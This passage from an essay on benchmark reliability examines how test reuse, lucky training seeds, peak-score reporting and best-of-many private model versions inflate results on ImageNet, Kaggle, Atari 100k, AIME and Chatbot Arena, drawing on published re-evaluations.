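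*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in this procedure. Only about ten workers had looked at each picture, so the selection frequencies were noisy. The raw Flickr pool also contained many confusing pictures, which ImageNet's makers had mostly filtered out of the original. A Flickr picture with a measured frequency of 0.75 was therefore more likely than an original ImageNet picture with the same frequency to be a confusing one that its workers had, by chance, selected unusually often.

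Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. Every coin in the first pile always lands heads, and every coin in the second is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and picks the coins from the second pile that also land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will qualify, but it's still fair. Selecting images this way creates a winner's curse, just as selecting models does elsewhere.

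In a simplified version of the problem, n workers judge each picture, and the true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The frequencies in the old test follow the same curve with α raised by 1. The matched set is then a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) resembles the old test and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. With ten workers and both parameters at 2, 29% of the matched pictures resemble the unfiltered pool.

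To measure the effect, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image. The old images averaged a selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the new ones had been slightly ahead in the original data. After adjusting for this difference and for the remaining noise, they estimated an accuracy drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points instead of 11.7. As a check, they repeated the original matching with five workers per image instead of ten. The drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if selection noise was causing it.

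The correction also lowers the slope, from 1.13 ± 0.05 by their calculation to 1.01 ± 0.09. This means newer models gain about as much on fresh images as on the old test, rather than more. At the lower end of the interval, 0.92, 8% of the gains on the old test would fail to carry over. So the best direct evidence for ImageNet rules out a large growth in overfitting, but the measured rate of progress could still be off by up to about a tenth.

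### New labels for the old images

Since Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's labelling procedure, a model that had learned the quirks of that procedure would do well on both the original and the new images. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer and colleagues (2020) instead kept the original images and replaced the labels.

ImageNet gives each picture a single label, even when the picture shows several objects, and some of its categories are indistinguishable, such as "sunglasses" and "sunglass". Beyer and colleagues used a varied group of models to generate candidate labels for each picture. They kept the original label where every model predicted it. For the other 24,889 pictures, five people judged whether each candidate label was right. Under the new scoring, a model's answer counts as correct if it matches any accepted label.

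Progress looked slower with the new labels, especially among the top-scoring models. Among the lower-scoring half of the models, each point gained on the old labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the higher-scoring half, which were generally more recent, it corresponded to a gain of only 0.51 points, about 40% less.

This is again partly because models score higher when several answers count as correct, which leaves them less room to improve. But Beyer and colleagues also found direct evidence that models had learned which of several correct answers ImageNet's labels tend to use. Pictures of desktop computers nearly always show a monitor and a keyboard too, and ImageNet has categories for both. A model that chose at random among the correct answers would match ImageNet's "desktop computer" label about 30% of the time, but two recent models matched it 71% of the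 time.

This isn't strictly test-set overfitting, because the training images were labelled through the same process. A model could pick up the habit without anyone tuning it on the test, and the advantage would carry over to new images labelled the same way. This shared error affected later models more than earlier ones, so it made the trend line too steep. The models did improve, though. When people reviewed their supposed mistakes, they found steadily fewer clear errors as ImageNet accuracy rose.

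### Retraining on a different dataset

Scoring a saved model on new images removes the luck of the old test images, but not luck in training. If a team trained its network five times and published the best copy, whatever made that copy better is stored in it and will help on new images too. Another team that trained the same design from scratch would, on average, get a worse result. Rescoring can therefore confirm that a particular model is good, but not that the method used to train it is.

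In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) retested nine well-known network designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), by training each from scratch on a dataset they had made as unlike ImageNet as possible. The dataset, also called ImageNot, has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each, like the part of ImageNet used for the contest, but none of the categories are the same. The images come from a huge collection of captioned web pictures. No human checked the labels. A language model compared each caption with the dictionary definition of a category, and the best matches became the examples for that category.

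Salaudeen and Hardt knew how the designs ranked on ImageNet, and they worried that they might unconsciously keep adjusting the training until they reproduced that ranking. They therefore decided beforehand to give every design the same tuning budget and to widen the range of settings only if a design failed to train at all.

The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their gains over AlexNet were also nearly identical on the two datasets, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, ranging from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet.

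This is a stronger test than rescoring, because it changes the images, categories, labelling and training run at once. It also suggests that a benchmark can rank models well even with many wrong labels. That fits with Beyer's result if the errors are of different kinds, since random labelling errors lower every model's score, while consistent ones raise the scores of models that learn them.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that had become popular and influential, and a design that did well on ImageNet through luck would have been less likely to catch on. The result therefore shows that the milestones were real, but it is weaker evidence for the many smaller claims between them. Second, the nine designs were easy to rank because their scores were spread over 28 points. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on CIFAR-10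 three times each, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped, though the order still held on average.

### A cleaner comparison on Kaggle

Rebuilt test sets always leave doubt about whether the new images are as hard as the old ones. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, avoids this problem. Competition organizers normally split the test data at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit answers for all of it without knowing which part is which. During the competition they see only their public score, which they can use to improve their next submission, and the private score decides the winner. A random split should make the two parts equally hard, so a public score consistently higher than the private one points to overfitting or selection.

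*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) covers 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and focuses most on the 34 scored by plain accuracy.

They first plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the points lay along the diagonal, where the two scores are equal, whereas serious overfitting would have made public scores keep rising while private scores stalled. The exception was a competition to recognize floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, whose organizers hadn't split the data truly at random.

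They then looked at only the top 10% of submissions by public score, which had the most opportunity to overfit. In two of the four competitions with the most submissions, the scores still matched closely. Public scores were about 1 point too high in a contest to predict insurance purchases and about 1 point too low in a speech recognition contest. Choosing submissions for their high public scores would cause some inflation even without any tuning, so the 1 point in the insurance contest includes the effects of both selection and tuning.

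Finally, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split of the test data would produce a gap at least as large as the real one, given the submission's total number of mistakes. In most of the groups of submissions they examined from those four competitions, large gaps were more common than chance would explain. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission.

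That is the pattern overfitting would produce. *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) points out that several of the Kaggle analyses indicate overfitting, even though Roelofs and colleagues mainly conclude that there is little evidence of it. Roelofs and colleagues had already noted that even a tiny gap is statistically significant with almost 200,000 test examples, as in the insurance contest, and that the calculation treats submissions as independent when many are near copies. The two positions are compatible, since some overfitting probably took place but was usually worth less than 1 point.

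Five of the accuracy competitions were exceptions, with unusually high public scores on average. Three had very small test sets, with as few as 90 examples in one part, a fourth drew all its data from brain recordings of seven people, and the fifth was the robot contest. Among the competitions with other scoring rules, contestants sometimes knew which examples were in the public part, and in one case a team found the test answers on a public website. Roelofs and colleagues reasonably set these cases aside as flawed experiments, and suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting. But many tests of language models, including HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified, have 500 problems or fewer, so the reassuring results from large Kaggle competitions don't automatically apply to them.

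Even in a healthy competition, the team leading the public leaderboard can lose on the private test data. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, with nearly 2,000 participants. The team in first place on the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth on the private data. Analysts later resampled the test data to see how stable the final ranking was. They found that first place was secure, but second and third could have swapped.

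### Why heavy reuse did so little damage

In theory, reusing the test sets could have distorted scores much more. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard results. If researchers choose k models without looking at the test and score them all on n questions, the largest error in any score is of the order of √(log k / n). If they use earlier test scores to choose later models, the error can be as large as √(k/n). For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, ignoring constant factors, these formulas give about 1 and 14 percentage points.

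Combining models selectively can produce the larger error. A contestant could submit many sets of random guesses, keep the ones that scored better than average, and take a majority vote among them for each answer. The combined answers would beat chance on that test even if the contestant knew nothing about the subject. Researchers don't usually work like this, and there are several possible explanations for how they avoid the larger error in practice.

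Mania and colleagues argue that the models are too similar to offer many separate chances at luck. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that any two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, on average. If two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ made their mistakes independently, they would agree on a share

e₁e₂ + (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)

of the images, which averages 62% for these models. A set of questions that happens to suit one model will therefore suit most of the others. Trying another similar model gives the researcher little new luck to select from, and the luck they all share moves the level of the trend line much more than its slope. By Mania and colleagues' calculation, even without similarity, 50,000 images are enough to score about 257,000 models chosen in advance, with a 95% chance that every score is within 1 point of the truth. Allowing for similarity raises that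 number about fourfold.

A second explanation is the number of possible answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, whose 2019 analysis Mania and colleagues cite, found that overfitting is slower when there are many categories. Intuitively, a random guess is right half the time with two categories but only once in a thousand times on ImageNet, so there are far fewer lucky guesses to exploit. But this can't fully explain the results, because some of the Kaggle competitions had only two categories, such as cats and dogs, and still showed little overfitting.

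Researchers' habits may also help. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a leaderboard that shows contestants a new score only when it clearly improves on their previous best. Contestants learn almost nothing from failed attempts, so they can't combine the parts that scored well by luck. When Blum and Hardt applied this rule to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings were very close to the actual ones. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers unintentionally follow a similar rule, because they build on methods that beat the record and ignore the rest.

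But that habit is also a form of selection, so a record score is still too high on average even where test-set overfitting is low.

Recht and colleagues say that they can't distinguish between the explanations using their data, and Mania and colleagues expect that several of them work together. The resilience doesn't seem to be limited to ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Mania and colleagues mention that the makers of a new test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, also found no overfitting.

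### What Hardt concludes, and where the conclusion stops

Hardt, who co-authored several of these studies, concludes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, not their accuracy scores.

Hardt gives two reasons why the stability of the 2010s may not last into the era of language models, the first of which is training data. Every ImageNet competitor could train on the same labelled images, but developers of language models use huge collections of web text whose contents outsiders don't know. A model may score higher because its training included material resembling the test. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. His remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. Without that, trend lines may be distorted, because newer models may have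 had more of this preparation than older ones, in which case the inflation in scores grows over time.

The second reason is that benchmarks for language models often combine many tasks into one ranking. Hardt treats this as an election in which each task votes on the models. Voting theory shows that no method of combining rankings is perfect, and Hardt argues that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive the combined ranking becomes to irrelevant changes, such as adding a few weak models. The evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle does not address this problem, because each of those tests had one task and one score.

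### From a stable order to a rate of progress

If models with very different scores keep their order on a fresh test, the trend's direction is right, but its slope could still be wrong. The table below gives the gain from an early or weaker model to one of the best, on the original test and on its replacement.

| Models | Replacement | Gain on original | Gain on replacement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
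| cuda-convnet to best CIFAR-10 model | New images (Recht and colleagues) | 9.9 | 18.0 | 1.82 |
| AlexNet to PNASNet | New images (Recht and colleagues) | 26.4 | 28.2 | 1.07 |
| AlexNet to EfficientNet V2 | New dataset (Salaudeen and Hardt) | 28 | 20 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50 to three best models combined | New labels (Beyer and colleagues) | 13.0 | 8.7 | 0.67 |

The better model wins in every row, but the size of its lead varies by a factor of up to 1.8 between the two tests. A rate in points per year therefore describes progress on a particular test. Comparisons between periods are safer as long as the ratio between the leads on the two tests stays constant, because a doubling of the pace on one test would then be a doubling on the other. The ratio changed with the new ImageNet labels, and a field that advanced steadily on the old labels would have slowed by about 40% on the new ones.

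A test that easily confirms large gaps can still be too noisy to rank models with similar scores. On the old ImageNet images, the first-place model scored 8.7 points higher than the 43rd, an average gap of 0.2 points per place. If two models agree on 85% of the images, the noise in the difference between their scores on 10,000 new images is about √(0.15/10,000), or 0.39 points. The gain of 28.2 points from AlexNet to PNASNet is more than 70 times that noise. But the average gap between neighbouring models is only about half the noise, so the better of the two would score lower about three times in ten. Recht and colleagues would have needed about 150,000 new images to make a gap of 0.2 points twice as large as the noise.

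## Atari agents and mathematical reasoning models: results from lucky runs

Most of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 studies rescored saved models, so they could not measure how much luck in training had affected the results. Luck has a larger effect in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, such as points in a video game. Two training runs of the same method can produce very different scores, so publishing the best of several runs can make a method look much better than it is.

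### Why two trainings of one method differ

A computer generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed. In reinforcement learning, the seed determines the network's initial values and the random moves that the agent tries while exploring. Small early differences can grow because the agent's early moves affect which situations it meets next, and therefore what it learns. An image classifier, by contrast, sees the same training pictures whatever it predicts.

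*GzDRL* (2026), which presents a system for training simulated robots, isolates the effect of the random seed on a hovering task. Five training runs with the same seed produced identical agents. Five runs with different seeds had final scores that averaged 18.1, with a standard deviation of 1.3, or about 7% of the mean.

Results vary far more on some tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two standard methods 100 times each on 59 robot-control tasks. Only about a third of the sets of scores were compatible with a normal distribution. Many sets were lopsided, and some had two peaks. On a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of the runs with PPO, a popular method, failed. At that rate, the chance of three runs all failing is 0.3³, or less than 3%, so if a researcher published the best of three, readers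 would nearly always see a method that works. The earlier best-of-k figures assume normal noise, so they are only a rough guide here.

### Atari 100k: three runs, five runs, a hundred runs

Atari 100k tests how well an agent can learn from little experience. The agent gets 100,000 steps, roughly two hours of human play, in each of 26 Atari games. Because the games award points on different scales, researchers convert each result to a human-normalized score:

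(agent's points − random player's points) / (human's points − random player's points)

Scores are normalized so that a random player gets 0 and the human reference gets 1. In the game Alien, for example, a random player averages 228 points and the human 7,128, so an agent with 842 points has a normalized score of 0.09. Papers usually summarized the scores from the 26 games by their median, which is noisy because it depends mostly on the one or two games in the middle.

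Published medians often came from a few runs. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), which introduced a method called DrQ, averaged its own results over five seeds and listed results from three seeds for a rival method, CURL.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) tested how far published Atari scores could be trusted. Rishabh Agarwal and four colleagues trained recent methods 100 times on each game. One of them, Max Schwarzer, had led the work on SPR, one of those methods. In *RLiable*, Agarwal and Castro (2021) report that the published medians were too high for CURL, DrQ and SPR, and too low for the older method DER.

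The table compares the medians listed in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), the SPR paper, with the new estimates. The last column comes from *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), which reused the 100-run results.

| Method | What it does | Published median | Median from 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | Tunes an older agent to learn from less play | 0.161 | Higher than published |
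| CURL | Also learns to match altered copies of a screen | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| DrQ | Trains on altered copies of each screen | 0.268 | Lower than published |
| SPR | Also learns to predict what comes next in the game | 0.415 | 0.396 |

The later paper lists a median of 0.313 for DrQ, but this figure is probably for a second variant of the method, so it can't be compared with the published 0.268.

CURL's claim held up worst. *CURL* (2020) reported a median of 17.5% of the human level, against 16.1% for DER, and better scores than DER on 19 of the 26 games. With 100 runs, CURL's median fell to little more than half the published figure, well below DER's. The DrQ paper had listed CURL even higher, at 24.8%. SPR's claim held up, since its median barely moved and it stayed far ahead of CURL and DER. A five-seed rerun in *NASDAQ* (2026) gave SPR a median of 42%, close to the original. Scores on individual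 games were still very noisy. SPR averaged 180 points on Bank Heist, with a 95% confidence interval from 34 to 432.

Other tests had similar problems. On Procgen, a set of games that change from one attempt to the next, Agarwal and Castro found that some methods had only a 50% to 70% chance of outperforming the method they had supposedly surpassed. At 50%, the two methods would be equally likely to score higher.

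### Reporting the best score reached in training

CURL's apparent lead also came partly from how its developers scored it. An agent's performance fluctuates during training, and a researcher can report either its average over the final games or its highest score at any of several checks along the way. Reporting the highest score creates a winner's curse even within a single training run.

Agarwal and colleagues found that CURL's evaluation had taken a maximum of this kind, whereas DER's had not. When they scored DER the same way as CURL, its results were far better than CURL's published ones. The scoring method affected the results more than the choice of agent did. Running more seeds would not have solved this problem, because every seed's score would still have included a lucky peak.

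Here, reporting peak scores made a newer method look better than an older one, so that apparent improvement in the series was false. The average inflation could also grow under the same reporting rule if later agents were less stable or their developers evaluated them more often.

### What happened to the Atari trend

The published median rose by 0.254 from DER to SPR. Re-estimation lowered SPR's median by 0.019 and raised DER's, so the re-estimated rise was less than 0.235. The published scores therefore overstated the gain by at least 8%. This error is modest compared with CURL's, whose published score was nearly twice its re-estimate.

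Progress over longer periods is much too large to be luck. Agarwal and Castro recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the runs from all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It needs fewer runs than the median to give a stable result. On this measure, CURL scored 0.113 and SPR 0.337, both from 100 runs. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* introduced an agent called IRIS that reached about 0.50 in 2022, and *Learning to Play Atari in a World of Tokens* (2024) reported 0.575. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) measured 0.84 for a 2023 method called BBF and 0.96 for a version that combines five copies of it. Scores have clearly risen, though the exact rate is uncertain because the figures come from different teams' tests.

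The choice of summary statistic can still reverse a single comparison. IRIS had a lower median than SPR, about 0.29 against 0.396, but a higher IQM. Researchers who don't fix the statistic before seeing the results could choose whichever one makes their preferred agent the winner.

Researchers have changed how they report results since 2021. Tanaka and Mahmood describe confidence intervals for the interquartile mean (IQM) as one of the field's most popular measures of uncertainty, and Feigenbaum and colleagues report them from five runs per game. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) does the same and averages each run's score over the last 10% of training instead of using its peak score.

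The number of runs is still low. *CRAX* (2026) reports results for several methods on eight simulated control tasks and shows how the confidence interval narrows with more seeds. The interval extended about 90% of the average score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first runs happened to agree. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, concludes that the usual intervals can't be trusted with fewer than about 100 seeds per method and task. Today's error bars are therefore better than none, but they can be too narrow.

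The 2021 study didn't measure whether selection became stronger over the period. Agarwal and Castro show that researchers ran fewer trainings as tests needed more computing. Five runs on 50 games at full length took over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Cutting the number of runs from 20 to 5 doubles the noise in an average, so selection could inflate scores more, but this doesn't show that it did. The few re-estimates don't show a steady increase in inflation either. DER's published median was too low, CURL's was 0.083 too high, and SPR's, published a few months after CURL's, was only 0.019 too high.

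### Thirty questions and many possible scores

A similar dispute began in 2025 over language models trained to solve mathematics problems. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through long chains of reasoning, along with smaller models trained to imitate R1's solutions. Many teams then tried to improve such small models. Some used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. Others used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, often from a stronger model.

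Researchers commonly tested mathematical reasoning models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest with 30 questions a year, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the reported improvement would remain if every model were tested under the same conditions.

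Hochlehnert and colleagues first ran nine models 20 times each with different seeds. The seeds affected only how the finished models chose their words, so the variation doesn't include luck in training. The researchers describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but most results in their main comparison varied less. For R1-Distill-1.5B, a small DeepSeek model, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 was 4.8 points over ten runs, and no model's exceeded 9. Even so, picking the best of five runs would give the small model a score about 5.6 points above its average.

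Other choices also moved the scores:

- **Temperature**, which controls how random the model's word choices are, changed results by up to 15 points.
- **Top-p**, a setting that excludes unlikely words, changed them by up to 8 points.
- **Hardware** changed one model's AIME score by up to 8 points, even with the same settings and several seeds.
- **Testing software** usually made a difference of 1 or 2 points, although one model scored 22.2 with one program and 17.7 with another.

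Hardware affects results through the same small arithmetic differences that made identical runs on SWE-bench Verified diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially severe in reasoning models.

A better temperature can really improve a model's answers, so not all of this variation is noise. But a team that tunes the settings only for its own model has the same unfair advantage as in metric learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore looked for good settings for each model, then ran every model on the same kind of machine. They tested each model on AIME ten times and averaged the results.

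### Which gains remained

The next table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost from its starting point in the standard re-evaluation. AIME 2025 was the newer contest at the time. MATH500 has 500 problems, and its scores vary much less from run to run.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
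| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |
| s1.1 | Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +6.7 | +13.7 | +3.7 |
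| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 | +11.2 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the Open-RS models, despite reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, showed no significant improvement under standard conditions. They found the same for STILL-3. Among the reinforcement learning methods applied to R1-Distill-1.5B, they judged that only DeepScaleR had produced clear improvement across the tests.

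The paper's verdict on STILL-3 is stricter than the AIME 2024 figures justify. A chart in the paper compares the new models' average scores with the spread of the old model's single runs, but averages of ten runs vary less than single runs. Counting only run-to-run noise, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a gain of 6 points is probably real on those questions, though it may say little about others. The binomial formula gives a model with R1-Distill-1.5B's accuracy a total standard deviation of 8.3 points on 30 questions. Run-to-run noise contributes 4.8 points, which leaves 6.7 from the draw of questions, since variances add. STILL-3's gain of only 1.7 points on AIME 2025 therefore supports the sceptical reading better than the chart does.

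Random word choice can't explain all of the reported gains either. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 answers per question for the original Open-RS evaluations. Averaging 32 answers cuts a standard deviation of 4.8 points to about 0.85, too little to produce gains that large. The choice of settings, hardware or training run, or a weak baseline, could have contributed, but the re-evaluation doesn't separate their effects.

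Reinforcement learning produced larger gains in models that hadn't already been trained on R1's solutions. LIMR gained 12 points on MATH500, and Open Reasoner Zero beat its starting model by at least 15 points on both AIME contests. But LIMR improved on AIME 2024 and not on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the older contest.

Supervised fine-tuning kept its gains more reliably than reinforcement learning did. s1.1 and OpenThinker both improved at least as much on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024. But both models had learned from solutions by R1, which DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't clearly favor supervised training. Selective reporting also occurred with supervised training. OpenThinker2, a successor to OpenThinker, did better than it on AIME but worse on three tests that its developers had left out of their announcement.

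### What later studies found

Two 2026 papers give consistent evidence that a single pass through AIME is unreliable. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 6 to 8 points on AIME 2024 across rounds with one answer per question. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 answers per question and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points, about what dividing the single-answer figures by √32 would predict.

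A standard calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a gain. For an 80% chance of finding a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each of the two methods needs about

15.7 × σ² / δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation of a run. With σ at 5 points, a difference of 5 points needs 16 runs of each method and a difference of 2 points needs 98. If the noise comes from word choice, researchers can repeat the answers fairly cheaply. If it comes from training, they have to train the model again.

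Repeating training runs often takes too much computing time. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) reports a single training seed for each method because one run took at least 120 hours. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) compares a new method with a standard one over three training runs and finds an average gain of 0.89 points across six tests. The gain was positive every time, but repeated training required too much computation for the researchers to check their other methods the same way. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) also used three training seeds. Its method raised the average mathematics score by 3.1 to 5.1 points on three models, although the ranges partly overlapped on AIME for the smaller models.

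Some small gains do reappear when researchers repeat the training. Other evidence suggests that the 2025 results don't reflect a general failure of reinforcement learning on new contests. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on four years of AIME before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 answers per question. Its scores rose by 8.1 points on the 2022 contest, 5.4 on 2023, 10.6 on 2024 and 13.1 on 2025. The largest gain was on the most recent contest, the opposite of what happened with LIMR.

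The two findings are compatible. Hochlehnert and colleagues had also found large gains on AIME 2025 for Open Reasoner Zero, which, like Qwen3-4B, did not start from a model distilled from R1.

The comparison is loose, however, because the two studies used different models and training recipes, and by 2026 the AIME 2025 questions had been public long enough to appear in training data.

### Progress across generations of models

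The failed claims concern small gains made after R1, but the larger gain before them held up. DeepSeek built R1-Distill-1.5B from the earlier Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and DeepScaleR's developers built their model from R1-Distill-1.5B, so all three are versions of one network. In the standard re-evaluation they scored, from oldest to newest, 11.3%, 28.7% and 37.0% on AIME 2024, and 5.7%, 22.3% and 30.3% on AIME 2025. The total gain was 25.7 points on AIME 2024 and 24.6 on AIME 2025, so about 96% of it carried over to the newer contest. Part of the gain from Qwen2.5-Math to R1-Distill may reflect the testing conditions, because Hochlehnert and colleagues set a much lower limit on answer length for the Qwen mathematics models, in line with those models' design.

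A trend line through these three models would therefore be nearly as steep on fresh questions as on the old ones. Adding up the gains each team reported over R1-Distill-1.5B would overstate progress, as it did in document search.

Hochlehnert and colleagues didn't measure whether selection grew stronger over time or whether later methods gained more from it. Their data would hardly allow it, since most of the reinforcement learning models they tested came out within a few months of each other. There are reasons to expect change in either direction. The number of competing methods has grown, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a "zoo" of them as changes to five parts of one algorithm, GRPO. With more variants, it is more likely that one will win by luck, although similar variants add fewer independent chances than their number suggests.

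Reporting has improved at the same time in some papers. *TGRL* (2026) repeats its 16-answer evaluations with five seeds, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) supplements the peak scores from 37 training runs with averages at the same two fixed points in every run. If careful reporting spreads, a chart that combines peak scores from 2025 with averages from later years will understate progress.

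## Chatbot Arena: publishing the best of many private versions

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, companies could test unreleased versions of their models under code names, see each version's rating in private, and publish only the rating of the version they released. Outsiders were able to roughly count these versions, which they couldn't do for the many runs and settings available to the developers of the mathematical reasoning models. In early 2025, researchers found 27 versions from Meta alone.

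### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request, reads two anonymous models' answers, and votes for the better answer or a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. The leaderboard started as an academic project in 2023. Its operator, first called LMSYS and then LMArena, is now a company called Arena.

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for rating competitors from pairwise contests. If two models have strengths θ₁ and θ₂, the first wins with probability

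θ₁ / (θ₁ + θ₂)

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts each strength θ to a score of 1000 + 400 × log₁₀ θ. A model 400 points ahead should win ten times for every loss. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time, and a 10-point lead only 51%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known critique of the leaderboard, includes a formula for the noise in a rating. For a model facing equally strong opponents, the standard deviation is about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. With 3,000 votes that is 6.3 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points to either side. With 1,000 votes, the interval extends about 22 points to either side.

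### Counting the hidden versions

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million votes with leaderboard snapshots covering 243 public models from 42 providers. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

The published records left out private tests. To find them, the researchers wrote a program that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. It collected 5,864 contests, which didn't affect the ratings because Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

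Twenty-seven private models gave answers that linked them to Meta, such as "Llama, trained by Meta." Google had ten and Amazon seven, while academic laboratories had none. A smaller search, of the leaderboard for models that interpret images, found another 16 from Meta. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it, and 14 private models gave no usable answer. Meta was also preparing a major release, Llama 4, at the time, so the counts may exaggerate how much it differed from other developers.

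Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know whether Meta released its highest-scoring version, or how much it gained if it did. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation and an experiment.

In the simulation, a company's versions had an average score of 1,200, and the company published the best one. With 20 versions, the published score was about 50 points above the average. An earlier version of the paper put the gain at about 100 points.

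For the experiment, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, in March 2025. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary luck. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±21 points, so the gap had a standard error of about 15. Models are packed so closely on the leaderboard that luck of this size separated the copies by several places. The 38-point gap between the different versions was a little over twice its standard error of 17. One version was probably better, but the true gap could have been anywhere from about 4 to 72 points.

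### A lucky rating or a better version

Private testing lets a company pick a version that got lucky votes, which inflates its score. It also lets the company pick a version that people really prefer, which is an improvement, at least on this test. Both effects usually raise the published score.

Suppose the true scores of a company's versions have a standard deviation of s, and the noise from the votes has a standard deviation of σ. If both are normally distributed, the highest observed score exceeds the average version's true score by

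m × √(s² + σ²)

on average, where m is the best-of-k multiple and is about 2.0 for 27 versions. This excess splits in proportion to the two variances, so a share σ²/(s² + σ²) is luck and the rest is real. The table applies the formula to 27 versions with 3,000 votes each.

| Spread of true scores (s) | Excess of the published score | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical) | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
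| 5 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

When the versions differ more in quality, a company gains more by choosing among them. But luck accounts for a smaller share of that gain, because a clearly better version tends to score highest despite the noise.

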